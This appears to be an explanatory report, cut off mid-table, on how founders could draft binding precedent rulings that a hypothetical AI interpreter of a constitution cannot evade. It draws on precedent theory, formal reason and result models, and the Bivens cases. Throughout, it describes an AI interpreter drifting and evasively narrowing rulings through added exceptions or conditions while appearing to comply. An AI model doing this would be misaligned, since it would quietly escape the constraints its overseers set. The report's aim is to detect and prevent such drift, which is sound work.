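# Drafting Binding Reference Rulings That an AI Interpreter Cannot Easily Distinguish Away

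## What a reference ruling is and how an interpreter can escape it

A reference ruling is a case decided in advance that the interpreter of a founding text, such as a constitution, charter or treaty, must treat as correct and binding. Here the interpreter is an AI system with authority to decide what the text requires in new cases, possibly for a very long time. Words like "discrimination" and "democracy" leave a lot open, and an interpreter's understanding of them can drift far over decades without any single decision looking strange. Fixed rulings help people detect this drift. If the founders record that a certain act counts as discrimination, and the AI interpreter denies it sixty years later, the founders' successors know that something has gone wrong.

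All of this is a proposal. No AI has this kind of authority over a founding text, and no institution issues reference rulings to bind an AI system. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes today's AI "constitutions" as documents encoding the values of AI models. These documents shape how a model behaves but do not make it a judge.

Courts have long tried to bind later courts with decided cases. The vocabulary of reference rulings comes from that practice, as does most of the evidence on how such rulings fail to bind.

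### One ruling and its parts

In an invented case, the founding text forbids discrimination against disabled people. An airline refused to let a passenger board with her assistance dog, which was on a leash. A tribunal held that the airline discriminated against her. It reasoned that she cannot travel without the dog, so an airline that refuses the dog refuses her.

Everything after "because" is the tribunal's stated reason for the outcome. Lawyers call the binding ground of a decision its *ratio decidendi*. In *Why Precedent Works*, Barber (2023) stresses that the ratio includes both the conclusion and the reason that led to it. His example is *Gilham v Ministry of Justice*, in which the UK Supreme Court held that a district judge was a "worker" and so had whistle-blower protection. Gilham's judicial office plainly matters to the ratio, and her name and gender plainly do not, but it is less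 clear whether the decision covers every judge or only district judges. Barber thinks that competent lawyers sort most facts by relevance almost without thinking, that they often cannot explain how they do it, and that a persuasive advocate can change how a fact is classified. In the airline case, the passenger's need for the dog is central and her name is irrelevant, but the relevance of the leash is less clear.

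Suppose the tribunal had added that an airline would also have to carry an assistance monkey. The decision would not have depended on that statement, so it would be a passing remark, or *obiter dictum*, and would not be binding. But *Analogy & Metaphor* (2011), a bibliography with an introduction to legal reasoning, quotes the legal scholar Neil Duxbury's observation that ratio and dicta "often blur into one another", and adds that a dictum may become the ratio of a later case.

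One option for a later interpreter is to follow the airline ruling, which means reaching the same result in a new case because that case is the same in the respects that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* separates this from analogy, where the new case is merely similar, and lists "when are two cases the 'same'?" among the main philosophical problems of the subject. For example, if a railway refuses a leashed assistance dog, whether the ruling covers the refusal depends on whether it mattered to the ruling that the carrier was an airline.

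The interpreter can also overrule a ruling by declaring that the tribunal got it wrong and that the ruling no longer counts. By definition, the interpreter may not do this to a reference ruling, but it can still escape one in two less obvious ways.

### The two escapes

A second passenger has a leashed assistance dog, and the airline refuses her because the dog is ill. The AI interpreter sides with the airline. It says it accepts the old ruling, but that nobody in that case considered a sick dog. This is called distinguishing. It adds an exception to the old ruling, so that refusing an assistance dog is discrimination *unless the dog is ill*.

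A third passenger uses a wheelchair, and her dog works off the leash so that it can fetch things for her. The interpreter sees in the record of the earlier case that the dog was leashed, and decides that the ruling covers only leashed dogs. The tribunal never relied on the leash, so the interpreter has added a requirement after the fact. This is restrictive reinterpretation, or an added condition.

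An exception and a condition can be logically equivalent, since "only leashed dogs" and "all dogs except unleashed ones" describe the same rule. But an interpreter bases an exception on something new in the later case and a condition on something already present in the earlier one. This difference matters to the drafter because she has the full record of the earlier case when she issues the ruling, so she could in principle go through it fact by fact and say which ones did not count. She cannot do that for the facts of cases that have not happened yet.

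Neither escape changes the original result. Even after a hundred such moves, the interpreter will still say that the airline discriminated against the passenger. If the record contains ten facts that play no part in the stated reason, such as the leash, the breed and the length of the flight, the interpreter can turn any combination of them into conditions. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the rule, counting the one with no added conditions, and every version gives the right answer in the original case. The narrowest requires all ten facts and will probably never apply again. Checking only the original outcome therefore doesn't show whether the interpreter has kept the ruling or left it with almost no effect on later cases.

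Ordinary legal doctrine limits this kind of narrowing only weakly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a later court may not narrow a ratio in a way that implies the earlier case was wrongly decided. Read as a limit on outcomes, this rule excludes none of the 1,024 versions. Formal models of precedent make the point precise, and the next section works through one. Under the result model, which *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains plainly, a ruling settles only new cases that are at least as strong for the side that won the original case.

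The tribunal's choice of words also matters, such as "airline" instead of "carrier" or "dog" instead of "animal". The *Notes* point out that the justification for a decision may not settle how abstractly to read it. In that case, the descriptions the court actually used may determine what the ruling covers.

### Honest and evasive distinctions

Distinguishing a ruling can be legitimate. Suppose the sick dog has a dangerous infection that spreads to people. The tribunal ruled on a healthy dog and never considered the risk of infecting other passengers, so an interpreter that adds an exception for this dog is doing its job. Now suppose the dog only has a sore paw. It endangers no one, and the passenger needs it just as much. An interpreter that still adds an exception because "this dog is ill" is using the illness as an excuse to avoid the ruling, even though it wrote the same sentence about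 the infected dog.

Evasive narrowing means using either route to escape a ruling because of a difference that does not matter under the ruling's own reason. The definition deliberately leaves out the interpreter's motives. An interpreter whose idea of disability has drifted may sincerely believe that a sore paw makes a decisive difference, and that damages the ruling as much as lying would. The leash condition is also judged by the ruling's reason. It has some justification if an unleashed dog would run loose through the cabin, but much less if the dog is trained to work off the leash and stays beside the wheelchair.

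The two are hard to tell apart from the outside. Barber lists ways a judge could get around a precedent: manipulate the findings of fact to make the cases look different, recite the old law while covertly applying another rule, misread past cases on purpose, or just ignore them. He argues that precedent is so ambiguous that bad faith is hard to separate from an honest mistake or a reasonable disagreement. Counting distinguished cases does not help much either. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) sorts the precedents that judges cite by outcome. If the cited case has the same outcome as the new one, it counts as applied, and if the outcome differs, it counts as distinguished. This works for labeling a dataset, but it gives the infected dog and the sore paw the same label.

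### Who has proposed case law for AI systems

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes the setting closest to this report's. It argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years. It mostly leaves open how likely this is. Such an institution would need a way to apply its old values to new dilemmas. One scheme the paper finds plausible is to store the values as one or more minds, such as an AI system that interprets rules like "preserve democracy". When a case is unclear, the institution would start a fresh copy of the AI, explain the situation, and ask for a decision.

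Much of the essay discusses how to catch drift in that judge. Less-informed copies question better-informed ones, and many copies hear the evidence in different orders to see whether they still agree. These checks rely on other minds, whereas a reference ruling is a written decision that humans can read for themselves. The essay comes close to this idea in places. It suggests that an AI system could talk through many edge cases with the institution's stakeholders, and that a central interpreter could settle unclear questions with a judgment call that everyone then coordinates around.

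*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) describes a more familiar institution, a court. The public would help write a constitution for AI models, and an "AI Court" would hear complaints that an AI system had violated it. The court's rulings would go into a public repository of "AI constitutional precedents". One might record that a lending system broke the principle of non-discrimination by turning down qualified applicants from certain minority neighbourhoods more often than comparable white applicants. Developers would train new models on the repository, and a model could cite the precedents behind a decision. People who disagreed could reply that their case was meaningfully different, or that the precedent itself was wrong. Abiri counts this human ability to distinguish precedents as a safeguard. Distinguishing becomes a problem for reference rulings when the AI interpreter can do it.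 Abiri does not describe the court as an AI judge, and he says that he is not offering a worked-out institutional design.

Abiri and Caputo (2026, *Alignment as Jurisprudence*) both draw on University of Washington research into aligning AI models with a repository of cases. The researchers collected legal questions from an internet forum and existing case studies, and asked legal experts which features affected their view of a good answer. A language model then varied those features in each case, such as a person's age, and members of the public judged the results. Caputo wrote mostly in 2024, when nobody had yet trained a model this way.

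Caputo thinks AI models already act much like judges. His criticism of the case method draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any case is like, and unlike, any other in infinitely many ways. A model therefore can't tell from decided cases alone which similarities matter. The experts' list of features helps, but only with the features they thought to include, and examples can't cover every possibility. Caputo wants the cases to come with principles of analogy and distinction, open to public debate, that guide how a model extends them. In the airline example, the model would receive the ruling with an explanation of why the dog mattered and the leash did not.

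### What changes when the interpreter is an AI system

Human judges can evade precedent too, but mostly they seem not to. Barber finds this puzzling, because there are few formal sanctions and judges are, in a phrase he borrows from the lawyer Carleton Allen, "only bound intellectually". His explanation is that judges belong to groups of colleagues and lawyers who share a sense of what a good legal argument looks like and criticise those who make bad ones. Departing from a weighty past decision also takes more effort than following it, because the judge must explain herself carefully.

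Neither of these is certain to hold when the interpreter is a language model. A model can quickly list fifty differences between two cases and write a respectable paragraph defending each, so following a ruling no longer takes less effort than distinguishing it. And if one model decides every case, there may be no colleagues in Barber's sense, because a second copy is likely to find the same bad distinction convincing for the same reasons. The fresh copies and varied briefings that Finnveden and colleagues suggest would catch some errors, mainly those caused by what a particular copy happened to read. They would do less to catch errors that all the copies are prone to make.

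The ban on overruling protects a ruling from open attack, but it also gives the interpreter more reason to narrow it. A court that thinks an old decision is wrong can say so openly if it has the power to overrule it. Without that power, it must either apply a decision it believes is wrong or find a reason why the decision does not cover the present case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the House of Lords, then England's highest court, held from the late nineteenth century until 1966 that it could not overrule itself. An AI interpreter under reference rulings would be in that position permanently.

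However, people can test an AI interpreter on thousands of simulated cases before giving it any authority, which nobody can do with a human judge. Caputo also suggests that models could be more objective than judges about which similarities matter, because they would not be seeking a particular political outcome. That may be right about political motives, but drift can produce evasive distinctions without any motive. The models may also not be capable enough. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, list telling a ratio from a dictum among the core difficulties for AI in judging, along with knowing whether a top court is bound by its own past decisions. They conclude that current techniques help with narrow problems but fail where a task needs discretion and reasons that others can check. A later section covers experiments on how language models interpret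 rules and precedents.

### The drafting devices

A drafter could stop the sore-paw exception by banning all exceptions, but then the airline would have to carry the infected dog. A device's rigidity cost is the set of wrong or outdated results, like this one, that it forces because it also blocks justified distinctions. Over a very long period, these results could be serious. Finnveden and colleagues warn that stable institutions with badly chosen, inflexible values could pose an existential risk. The devices below are meant to improve on a flat ban.

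The simplest safeguard is to state the reason for the ruling, which gives later readers something to measure a proposed distinction against. A drafter can also list the material facts, so that an interpreter cannot later treat the leash as a condition if it is not on the list. The tribunal can issue an official rule summary with its decision, a short general rule that serves as the authoritative version of what it decided. With resolved variants, the drafter changes the facts and decides the changed case in advance, for example by ruling that the same airline would still have discriminated against the same passenger if there had been no leash. A tribunal can also rely on a line of consistent rulings whose incidental facts differ. This follows *jurisprudence constante*, the civil-law doctrine that a settled line of cases carries an authority that a single case lacks. The founding text can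 also require the interpreter to justify every distinction it draws. Before issuing a ruling, the drafters can have a language model attack the draft with as many distinctions as it can produce, then rewrite the parts that allow bad ones.

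## A formal example: the assistance-animal rulings

All 1,024 readings of the airline ruling give the right answer in the original case. What is wrong with the narrowest of them depends on whether a ruling binds later courts only to its result on those facts or also to the tribunal's reason. The philosopher John Horty has set out a formal model of each view. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, examines what happens to both models when later courts may add conditions to an old reason. His running example is also an airline that refuses a passenger's animal. He writes about human courts, but the mathematics is the same if an AI interpreter replaces the later court.

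### Factors, reasons and rankings

A factor is a legally relevant fact that favours one side. Mullins mostly uses three: the animal was on a leash or in a cage, it was the passenger's assistance animal, and it posed a safety or hygiene risk. The first two favour the passenger, and the third favours the airline. A reason is any set of factors that favour the same side. A case consists of all the factors in the dispute, the reason the court gave, and the winner. Every factor in the reason must be among the factors in the dispute, so a court can't base its decision on a leash if the animal wasn't on one.

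In each case, the reason the court cited for the winner outranks every reason the loser had on those facts, as does any larger reason that includes it. A set of rulings is inconsistent if it ranks one reason both above and below another. On the reason model, a later court may decide a new case for either side, as long as adding its decision and reason does not make the existing set inconsistent. If a decision for one side would make the set inconsistent whatever reason the court gave, the other side must win.

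In Mullins's opening case, the animal is a leashed pet crocodile, and the airline wins because of the risk. This ranks risk above the leash. A later passenger has a leashed assistance dog that also presents a risk. The court can find for her because the dog is an assistance animal. The crocodile wasn't one, so no ruling had weighed that fact against risk. The court can't rely on the leash, since the crocodile's owner already lost on that argument. In finding for her, the court distinguishes the crocodile case in the ordinary way, leaving that ruling intact and adding a new ranking, with "assistance animal" above "risk".

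Suppose the founders adopt this decision about the dog as a reference ruling. The table lists it alongside the other cases Mullins uses.

| Case | Facts for the passenger | Facts for the airline | Stated reason | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile | leash or cage | risk | risk | airline |
| Assistance dog (the reference ruling) | leash or cage, assistance animal | risk | assistance animal | passenger |
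| Ticketed assistance dog | assistance animal, separate ticket | risk | assistance animal | passenger |
| New case | assistance animal | risk | none yet | undecided |

### The unleashed dog

In the new case the passenger has an assistance dog that presents the same risk and is not on a leash. To rule for the airline, an interpreter can cite only the risk as a reason. That would rank the risk above the dog's status as an assistance animal, contradicting the reference ruling, which ranks them the other way round. So on the reason model the passenger must win. The interpreter can't distinguish the ruling either, because that requires at least one fact in the airline's favour that the earlier case lacked, and there isn't one.

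Under the result model, the old ruling does not bind the interpreter in the new case. The model ignores the ruling's stated reason and applies the ruling only to cases that are at least as strong for the passenger. Such a case must contain every factor that favored the passenger in the old case and no factor favoring the airline that was absent from it. The new case has no leash, so it is weaker. Mullins, following Horty, connects this model to the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart's theory that a precedent binds through its material facts.

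An interpreter working under the reason model can reach the same result in one step, by announcing that the reference ruling rested on two facts together, that the dog was an assistance animal and that it was on a leash. Both facts are in the record. Under the ruling, the risk now ranks below that combination, but no longer below "assistance animal" alone. The interpreter can then decide a later case for the airline without contradicting the ruling, and the first passenger still wins her case.

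Mullins puts two limits on reinterpretation. The new reason must contain the old one, so a court cannot recast a reason for the airline as a reason for the passenger. It must also be true of the original facts. In his example, a court cannot reread the crocodile ruling as resting on the risk plus the owner's failure to give advance notice, because that owner did not fail to give notice. He proves that reinterpretation within these limits never makes a consistent set of rulings inconsistent and never frees a court from an outcome that the result model requires. The result model therefore sets a minimum level of constraint, but a weak one, because it does not bind a court in a new case that lacks even one of the facts that happened to help the winner.

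Courts do this in practice. Mullins's example is the English doctrine of common employment, which made employees, not their employers, liable for injuries to fellow employees. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading the earlier precedents as applying only to employees engaged in the same enterprise or activity. English law has since abolished the doctrine, so the example also shows how narrowing can help a court avoid applying bad law.

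### How stated reasons stop mattering

A drafter might hope that another ruling would keep the reason fixed. In the ticketed-dog case, the passenger had bought a separate ticket for her assistance dog, and she won for the same stated reason as before. The unleashed dog's owner then has two precedents in her favour.

The interpreter now needs only to add "leashed" to the reason of one ruling and "ticketed" to the reason of the other. The new dog has neither a leash nor a ticket, so neither ruling applies. Mullins then considers the limit of this process, in which the court replaces every stated reason with the complete list of factors that favoured the winner. He proves that the reason model then requires exactly the outcomes that the result model required of the original rulings. This is his Observation 3, the collapse result, which builds on an earlier proof by Horty. It holds because a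 reason that lists every factor in the winner's favour covers a new case only when the case has all of them, which is also the result model's test.

So if nothing restricts reinterpretation, stated reasons add no formal constraint. A determined interpreter would end up with the same obligations whether the tribunal explained well why assistance animals matter or gave no reasons at all. Long before anyone modelled this kind of reinterpretation, the legal realist Karl Llewellyn described its extreme form as "confining the case to its particular facts".

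Mullins does not conclude that reasons are useless. On the result model, an interpreter faced with the unleashed dog does not have to follow the old ruling or even mention it. On the reason model, the old reason plainly covers the dog, so the interpreter has to reinterpret the ruling before it can decide for the airline. This gives people trying to detect drift an announced reinterpretation to look for, but it does not stop the interpreter from making one.

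### Making related rulings move together

The escape from the two dog rulings depended on adding a different condition to each. That looks suspect, since the tribunal gave the same reason both times. Mullins formulates a possible constraint based on this intuition. In his Definition 9, two rulings are related if they have the same stated reason and share at least one factor on the losing side. In Definition 10, a court that adds a condition to one ruling must add it to every related ruling, and the enlarged reason must be true of the facts in all of them.

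Both dog rulings rest on "assistance animal" and both involve a risk, so they are related. The interpreter cannot add "leashed" to the reason in both rulings, because the ticketed dog's case involved no leash, or add "ticketed", because the first dog had no ticket. The original reason still applies, so the owner of the unleashed dog wins.

Under this constraint, an interpreter can build narrower reasons only from favourable facts that all the related rulings share. Repeating a reason therefore limits narrowing only if the facts vary. After ten rulings about leashed assistance dogs, an interpreter can still limit the reason to leashed dogs, just as it could after one.

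The definition is deliberately simple and has a small gap, though Mullins offers it mainly as an illustration. Mullins states that every case is related to itself, but a ruling with no facts on the losing side has no such fact to share with any ruling, including itself. A drafter can avoid the problem by always recording at least one fact in the loser's favour, which she should do anyway because a ruling without opposing facts does not rank its reason above anything.

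Mullins doubts that the constraint is a strict legal limit. On the view of precedent he uses, a court has authority only over the facts before it, and later courts must treat its decision as correct on those facts. If courts were strictly required to reinterpret related rulings together, a reason would have force beyond the facts of any case in which a court had applied it. He is inclined to see the constraint as a matter of coherence. A court that narrows one dog ruling but not the other does nothing formally impermissible, but it will look "opportunistic or unprincipled" and struggle to justify itself.

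Such criticism restrains judges who have colleagues, but it may not restrain an AI interpreter. However, Mullins's doubt comes from a theory about the authority of common-law courts, and founders don't have to accept those courts' limits. They could make the constraint strict by writing into the founding text that the interpreter must read related reference rulings alike. They would still need a better definition of "related" than the illustrative one.

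### Choosing which cases to decide

Mullins writes about courts, which have to take the disputes that litigants bring them, but the drafter of a reference ruling can also invent hypothetical variants and decide those. The calculations below apply his definitions to the drafter's situation and are not in his article.

If a ruling contains *k* facts that favoured the winner but are not part of the stated reason, the interpreter can choose from 2ᵏ − 1 narrower reasons, or three if there are two such facts. Facts that favour neither side, such as the passenger's name, do not count because they are not factors in the model.

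The drafter could issue a variant for each incidental fact. If the original dog had a leash and a ticket, one variant would drop the leash and another the ticket. If related rulings must move together, these two variants eliminate all three narrower reasons. If they need not move together, the variants do not settle the case of a dog with neither a leash nor a ticket, just as Mullins's two rulings did not.

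A single variant does better if it removes both the leash and the ticket. The drafter keeps the risk and rules that the passenger still wins because the dog is an assistance animal. The variant contains no favourable fact outside this stated reason, so the interpreter has no such fact to add to the rule as a condition. The variant also binds on the result model, because any later case with an assistance animal and no new fact for the airline is at least as strong for the passenger. Even if the interpreter keeps narrowing the original ruling, the variant will decide the unleashed dog's case.

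Under the result model, the stripped variant governs exactly the cases that the original ruling governed under the reason model before anyone tampered with it. The drafter has used an outcome, which the interpreter may not change, to determine which cases the ruling governs, as the stated reason was supposed to do. This holds whether or not Mullins's constraint on related rulings is strict.

The wording of the variant matters because an interpreter that may not add a condition can try to turn it into an exception, by saying that the *absence* of a leash is a new fact in the airline's favour. Mullins considers this manoeuvre as a way of saving the reason model, since it would turn every added condition into ordinary distinguishing. He grants that it looks natural for leashes, but he does not think it works everywhere. If the record does not mention a leash, it is unclear whether a court should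 assume there was none. The absence of a helpful fact is also sometimes neutral. In a trade-secrets dispute, a bribe to the plaintiff's employee counts against the defendant, but the absence of a bribe does not count in the defendant's favour. Mullins also notes recent work by Gabe Broughton showing that a very plausible way of adding such negative factors makes the reason model collapse as well.

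The drafter can easily fix this by stating in the variant that the dog was *not* on a leash, rather than leaving the leash out. The ruling for the passenger then already accounts for both the missing leash and the risk. If the variant doesn't mention a leash, the interpreter can claim that the dog might have been on one.

New facts on the airline's side are harder to deal with. In the sore-paw case, the interpreter would make an exception for dogs with minor ailments. A variant in which the dog has a sore paw and the passenger still wins closes only that exception. Another variant, in which the passenger gave no advance notice, closes one more. The case of a dog with a sore paw whose owner also gave no notice remains open, because no ruling has ranked the two facts together against the stated reason. A single variant containing both facts would close each exception and the combination. A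 variant with *m* opposing facts closes all 2ᵐ − 1 combinations of them. But the drafter can include only the opposing facts she thinks of, while the favourable ones are all in her record.

This suggests that the drafter should choose variants by looking for the weakest case that the winner should still win. The drafter should remove every incidental advantage, add every opposing fact that shouldn't matter, and decide that case. This also tests the ruling. If the founders hesitate to rule the same way once the leash is removed, the leash was not incidental, and they should include it in the stated reason. If they rule the same way and are wrong, they are responsible for the resulting rigidity, because the interpreter cannot honestly restore a condition they expressly rejected.

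More variants also mean more chances of contradiction. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) points out that Horty's models assume the rulings are consistent, though real collections may not be. It looks for ways to resolve conflicts by the rank of the court and the date of the decision. Neither would help with reference rulings that the same founders issue on the same day. The founders would have to check for conflicts before issuing any rulings, which is a mechanical task once someone has listed the factors.

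### The dispute over what binds

In the calculations, a ruling's lasting effect is a ranking of reasons. Legal theorists disagree about whether rulings work this way, and the answer affects what a ban on overruling covers.

In the introduction to *The Logic of Precedent*, Horty (2025) explains the positions with an example about two parents. Jack and Jo have agreed to respect each other's decisions about their children. Jo lets Emma stay up to watch TV because she is nine. The next night Max, who is twelve, asks Jack for the same thing, and Jack refuses because Max hasn't done his homework. Max objects that the house now has a rule that children aged nine or over can stay up.

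On the rule model, Max has correctly described what Jo's decision did. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin defend a strict version, which Horty calls the serious rule model. The rule from an earlier case controls every later case it covers, unless the later court has the authority to overrule it and does so. On this view, Jack's homework exception amends Jo's rule, and Mullins notes that distinguishing can amount to covert overruling. An AI interpreter that may not overrule could not distinguish either. It would then have no way to avoid applying a ruling, but, as with any flat ban on exceptions, it would have to allow the infected dog on the plane.

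According to Horty, most theorists allow later courts to modify the rule. If courts could modify it at will, it would not constrain them, so Joseph Raz, drawing on A. W. B. Simpson, set two conditions. The later court may only narrow the rule, and the narrowed rule must still support the result in the original case and in any later case that relied on it. Horty tries some replacements for Jo's rule. "Girls can stay up" fails the first condition because it would also let a seven-year-old girl stay up. "Children of nine or over who have finished their dinner can stay up" fails the second because Emma hadn't finished hers.

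These conditions stop Jack from contradicting Jo, but they don't stop him from being unfair. He could rule that "children of nine or over can stay up, unless they are boys", which narrows Jo's rule and keeps Emma's result but sends Max to bed. A drafter who relied on the Raz and Simpson conditions alone would leave the interpreter free to narrow a ruling just as unfairly, for example by adding an exception based on an animal's sore paw.

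*Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (Horty, 2015) proves that two apparently different models of precedent are equivalent, and argues that courts are better understood as building a shared ranking of reasons, one decision at a time, than as repeatedly editing rules. On this view, Jack has left Jo's decision unchanged and added the information that unfinished homework outweighs being old enough.

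This gives Horty a principled way to separate the two escapes. Distinguishing adds rankings that later courts must respect. Mullins proves that restrictive reinterpretation adds none and may remove some. Horty calls this practice "negative distinguishing" and classes it as implied overruling. If he is right, a founding text that forbids overruling also forbids adding conditions to past rulings, including a leash requirement that an interpreter adds because the record mentions a leash.

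Grant Lamond would not draw the line there. In *Do Precedents Create Rules?*, Lamond (2005) argues that a precedent creates no rule. On his view, it is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct. Mark McBride (2018) contends in *No Reasons* that Lamond misdescribes Raz's rule-based account, which Lamond contrasts with his own. In later work that Mullins discusses, Lamond holds that courts rarely state their ratio expressly, and that even when they do, later courts are bound by the substance of the decision rather than its formulation. He treats reliance on an unmentioned fact of the old case as a second common way of distinguishing, and thinks that for most purposes it makes no difference whether this is called distinguishing or reinterpreting.

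A common-law court has good reasons to accept Lamond's position. Judges write under time pressure about the dispute in front of them, and it would be odd if a careless adjective bound their successors for a century. But the position is a problem for a drafter. If later readers construct the ratio, then the AI interpreter constructs it, and the founders' careful wording is only evidence of what they meant.

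Mullins takes a position between the two. He agrees with Horty that an added condition takes authority away from the earlier court, and so needs a justification that distinguishing does not. But he calls it "constrained overruling", because it leaves the facts and outcome of the old case unchanged. He sees good reasons to allow it only in jurisdictions whose courts may also overrule. He also cites the American scholar Richard Re, who accepts narrow readings of a precedent only where the precedent is ambiguous.

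An AI interpreter under reference rulings has no power to overrule, so on Mullins's argument it should have no power to add conditions either. Broughton's *Vertical Precedents in Formal Models of Precedential Constraint* (2019) supports a similar conclusion, arguing that a model can capture the American doctrine of precedent only if it separates a court's own precedents from those of a superior court. Founders who issue reference rulings are in the position of the superior court.

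Still, founders would be unwise to leave this to legal theory, since Horty and Lamond would read the same ban on overruling differently. The founding text can settle the argument with Lamond by stipulating, in one sentence, that the interpreter may not add conditions to the stated reason of a reference ruling. But the interpreter could still call the missing leash a new fact and present its condition as an exception, so the founders also need the stripped variant to cover that case.

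### Who lists the factors

Every result above assumes a finished list of factors, each already assigned to one side. In a real dispute under the arrangement considered here, the AI interpreter would write that list.

This power is broad because, on the reason model, one new factor on the losing side is enough to distinguish a ruling, and the model has no test of how much that factor matters. If "the dog has a sore paw" is listed as a factor for the airline, it creates an exception just as "the dog has a contagious disease" does, since neither is in the reference ruling. The tribunal's explanation of why the dog matters is what makes the sore paw a bad excuse, but the model leaves that explanation out because it treats a reason as only a set of factors. In a related simplification, which Mullins acknowledges, the model goes directly from factors to an outcome, while real legal reasoning often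 passes through intermediate steps.

According to Frederick Schauer's *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, the maxim that courts should treat like cases alike is close to an empty tautology until someone supplies a substantive criterion of likeness. In Mullins's model the list of factors is that criterion, so a ban on overruling protects nothing if the interpreter may revise the list at will.

The founders could fix the list themselves, but that would exclude facts nobody had thought of. They would still have to decide how finely to describe each fact. Mullins's factors are either present or absent, and he notes that they omit degrees. A dog that might shed on a seat and a dog that might start an outbreak therefore both present "a safety or hygiene risk". In the stripped variant, the passenger wins despite such a risk. If the infected dog's illness counts as the same risk, the airline must carry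 the dog. If a contagious disease is a separate factor, the interpreter may let the airline refuse the dog, but it might then treat a sore paw as a separate factor too.

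## How the US Supreme Court confined Bivens to its facts

In Mullins's model, whoever writes the list of factors has most of the power. The US Supreme Court has used that power on one of its own precedents, the 1971 decision *Bivens*, which let people sue federal agents for damages. The Court has never overruled *Bivens*, but since 1980 it has refused every request to extend it. Its opinions show how a court can keep narrowing the set of cases a precedent governs while leaving the precedent in force.

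### Three wins for plaintiffs

According to the complaint in the Supreme Court's *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), federal narcotics agents entered Bivens's apartment without a warrant, searched it and arrested him, all without probable cause. An 1871 statute lets people sue state officials who violate their constitutional rights, but Congress had passed nothing similar for federal officials. The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures, does not mention damages. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Bivens v. Six Unknown Agents of Federal Bureau of Narcotics*, the government argued that Bivens could still sue the agents for trespass in state court.

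The Court let Bivens sue under the Fourth Amendment itself. It held that a violation "by a federal agent acting under color of his authority" gives the victim a claim for damages, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor quotes in her partial dissent in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022). The 1971 Court reasoned that an agent acting in the name of the United States can do far more harm than an ordinary trespasser, and that the interests state trespass law protects may conflict with those the amendment protects. It added that the case involved "no special factors counselling hesitation", such as a question of federal fiscal policy.

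The Court allowed two more such suits in the next decade. In *Davis v. Passman* (1979), an assistant sued under the Fifth Amendment after a congressman fired her because she was a woman. In *Carlson v. Green* (1980), a prisoner's estate sued under the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment, after federal jailers failed to treat his asthma.

The Court has not extended *Bivens* since *Carlson*. In *Egbert* it counted eleven earlier refusals, and *Egbert* and a 2025 case bring the total to thirteen. Some of the losing claims closely resembled the successful ones. *Chappell v. Wallace* (1983) was a discrimination suit like *Davis*, except that the defendants were military officers. *Malesko* (2001) concerned medical care in prison, like *Carlson*, but the defendant was a private company that ran the prison.

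### What makes a difference "meaningful"

The current test comes from the Supreme Court's *Ziglar v. Abbasi* (2017). Six men detained in Brooklyn after the September 11 attacks sued senior officials over the harsh detention policy and a warden for letting guards abuse them. The appeals court had held that a claim was not new, and could go ahead, if an earlier *Bivens* case involved the same constitutional right and the same kind of injury.

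The Supreme Court rejected this approach because the claim in *Malesko* would have passed it. It held instead that a context is new if the case is "different in a meaningful way" from the three earlier cases. The Court gave a non-exhaustive list of differences that could matter: the rank of the officers, the constitutional right, how general or specific the official action was, how much guidance courts had given, the law the officer was operating under, the risk of intruding on other branches, and possible special factors that the earlier cases had not considered. If the context is new, a court then asks whether any special factor counsels hesitation, and if one does, the plaintiff loses.

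The last item on the list describes ordinary distinguishing in general terms. Several others let a judge turn details of the old record into conditions for following the case. The larger problem is that the Court asks whether a difference gives a reason to leave the matter to Congress, not whether it bears on why Bivens won. An officer's rank can therefore be a "meaningful" difference even if it makes an illegal search no less harmful and state trespass law no better a substitute.

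The day after the decision, Stanford Law School's *The Ziglar v. Abbasi Decision* (2017) predicted that many claims of constitutional wrongdoing would not survive the test as the Court had applied it. Five years later, in *Egbert*, the Supreme Court made the test even harder to pass. It said that the two steps often come down to whether there is any reason to think Congress might be better equipped to create the remedy, and that one reason is enough to defeat the claim. The Court added that judges often cannot predict the effects of a new damages claim across the whole government, and that this uncertainty alone is a special factor that defeats the claim. Under a similar rule, an AI interpreter could reject the next claim by a passenger with an assistance dog because it wasn't sure what would happen if she won.

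### Sorting the differences

In *Hernandez v. Mesa* (2020), a Border Patrol agent standing in Texas shot and killed a fifteen-year-old boy on the Mexican side of the border. *Egbert* concerned a US citizen who owned an inn on the Canadian border. He said that a Border Patrol agent had come onto his property to check a guest's immigration status, refused to leave and thrown him to the ground. He also said that when he complained, the agent retaliated, including by prompting a tax audit.

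The table lists the main differences the Court relied on in these two cases and in the *Ziglar* claim about guards' abuse. The Court does not describe them as added exceptions or added conditions, so the last column is a matter of judgement.

| Claim | Difference the Court relied on | Escape |
|---|---|---|
| *Ziglar*, abuse by guards | Fifth Amendment; *Carlson* was under the Eighth | condition |
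| *Ziglar*, abuse by guards | Courts had given less guidance on this duty than on medical care | condition |
| *Ziglar*, abuse by guards | Other remedies might exist, such as an injunction | exception |
| *Ziglar*, abuse by guards | A 1995 statute on prisoners' suits created no damages claim | exception |
| *Hernandez*, shooting | The shooting affected relations with Mexico | exception |
| *Hernandez*, shooting | A suit could undermine border security | exception |
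| *Hernandez*, shooting | Congress had repeatedly declined to allow damages for injuries abroad | exception |
| *Egbert*, excessive force | A suit could undermine border security | exception |
| *Egbert*, excessive force | The Border Patrol had its own grievance procedure | exception |
| *Egbert*, retaliation | First Amendment, a right not at issue in the earlier three | condition |
| *Egbert*, retaliation | Fear of lawsuits could inhibit officials | exception |

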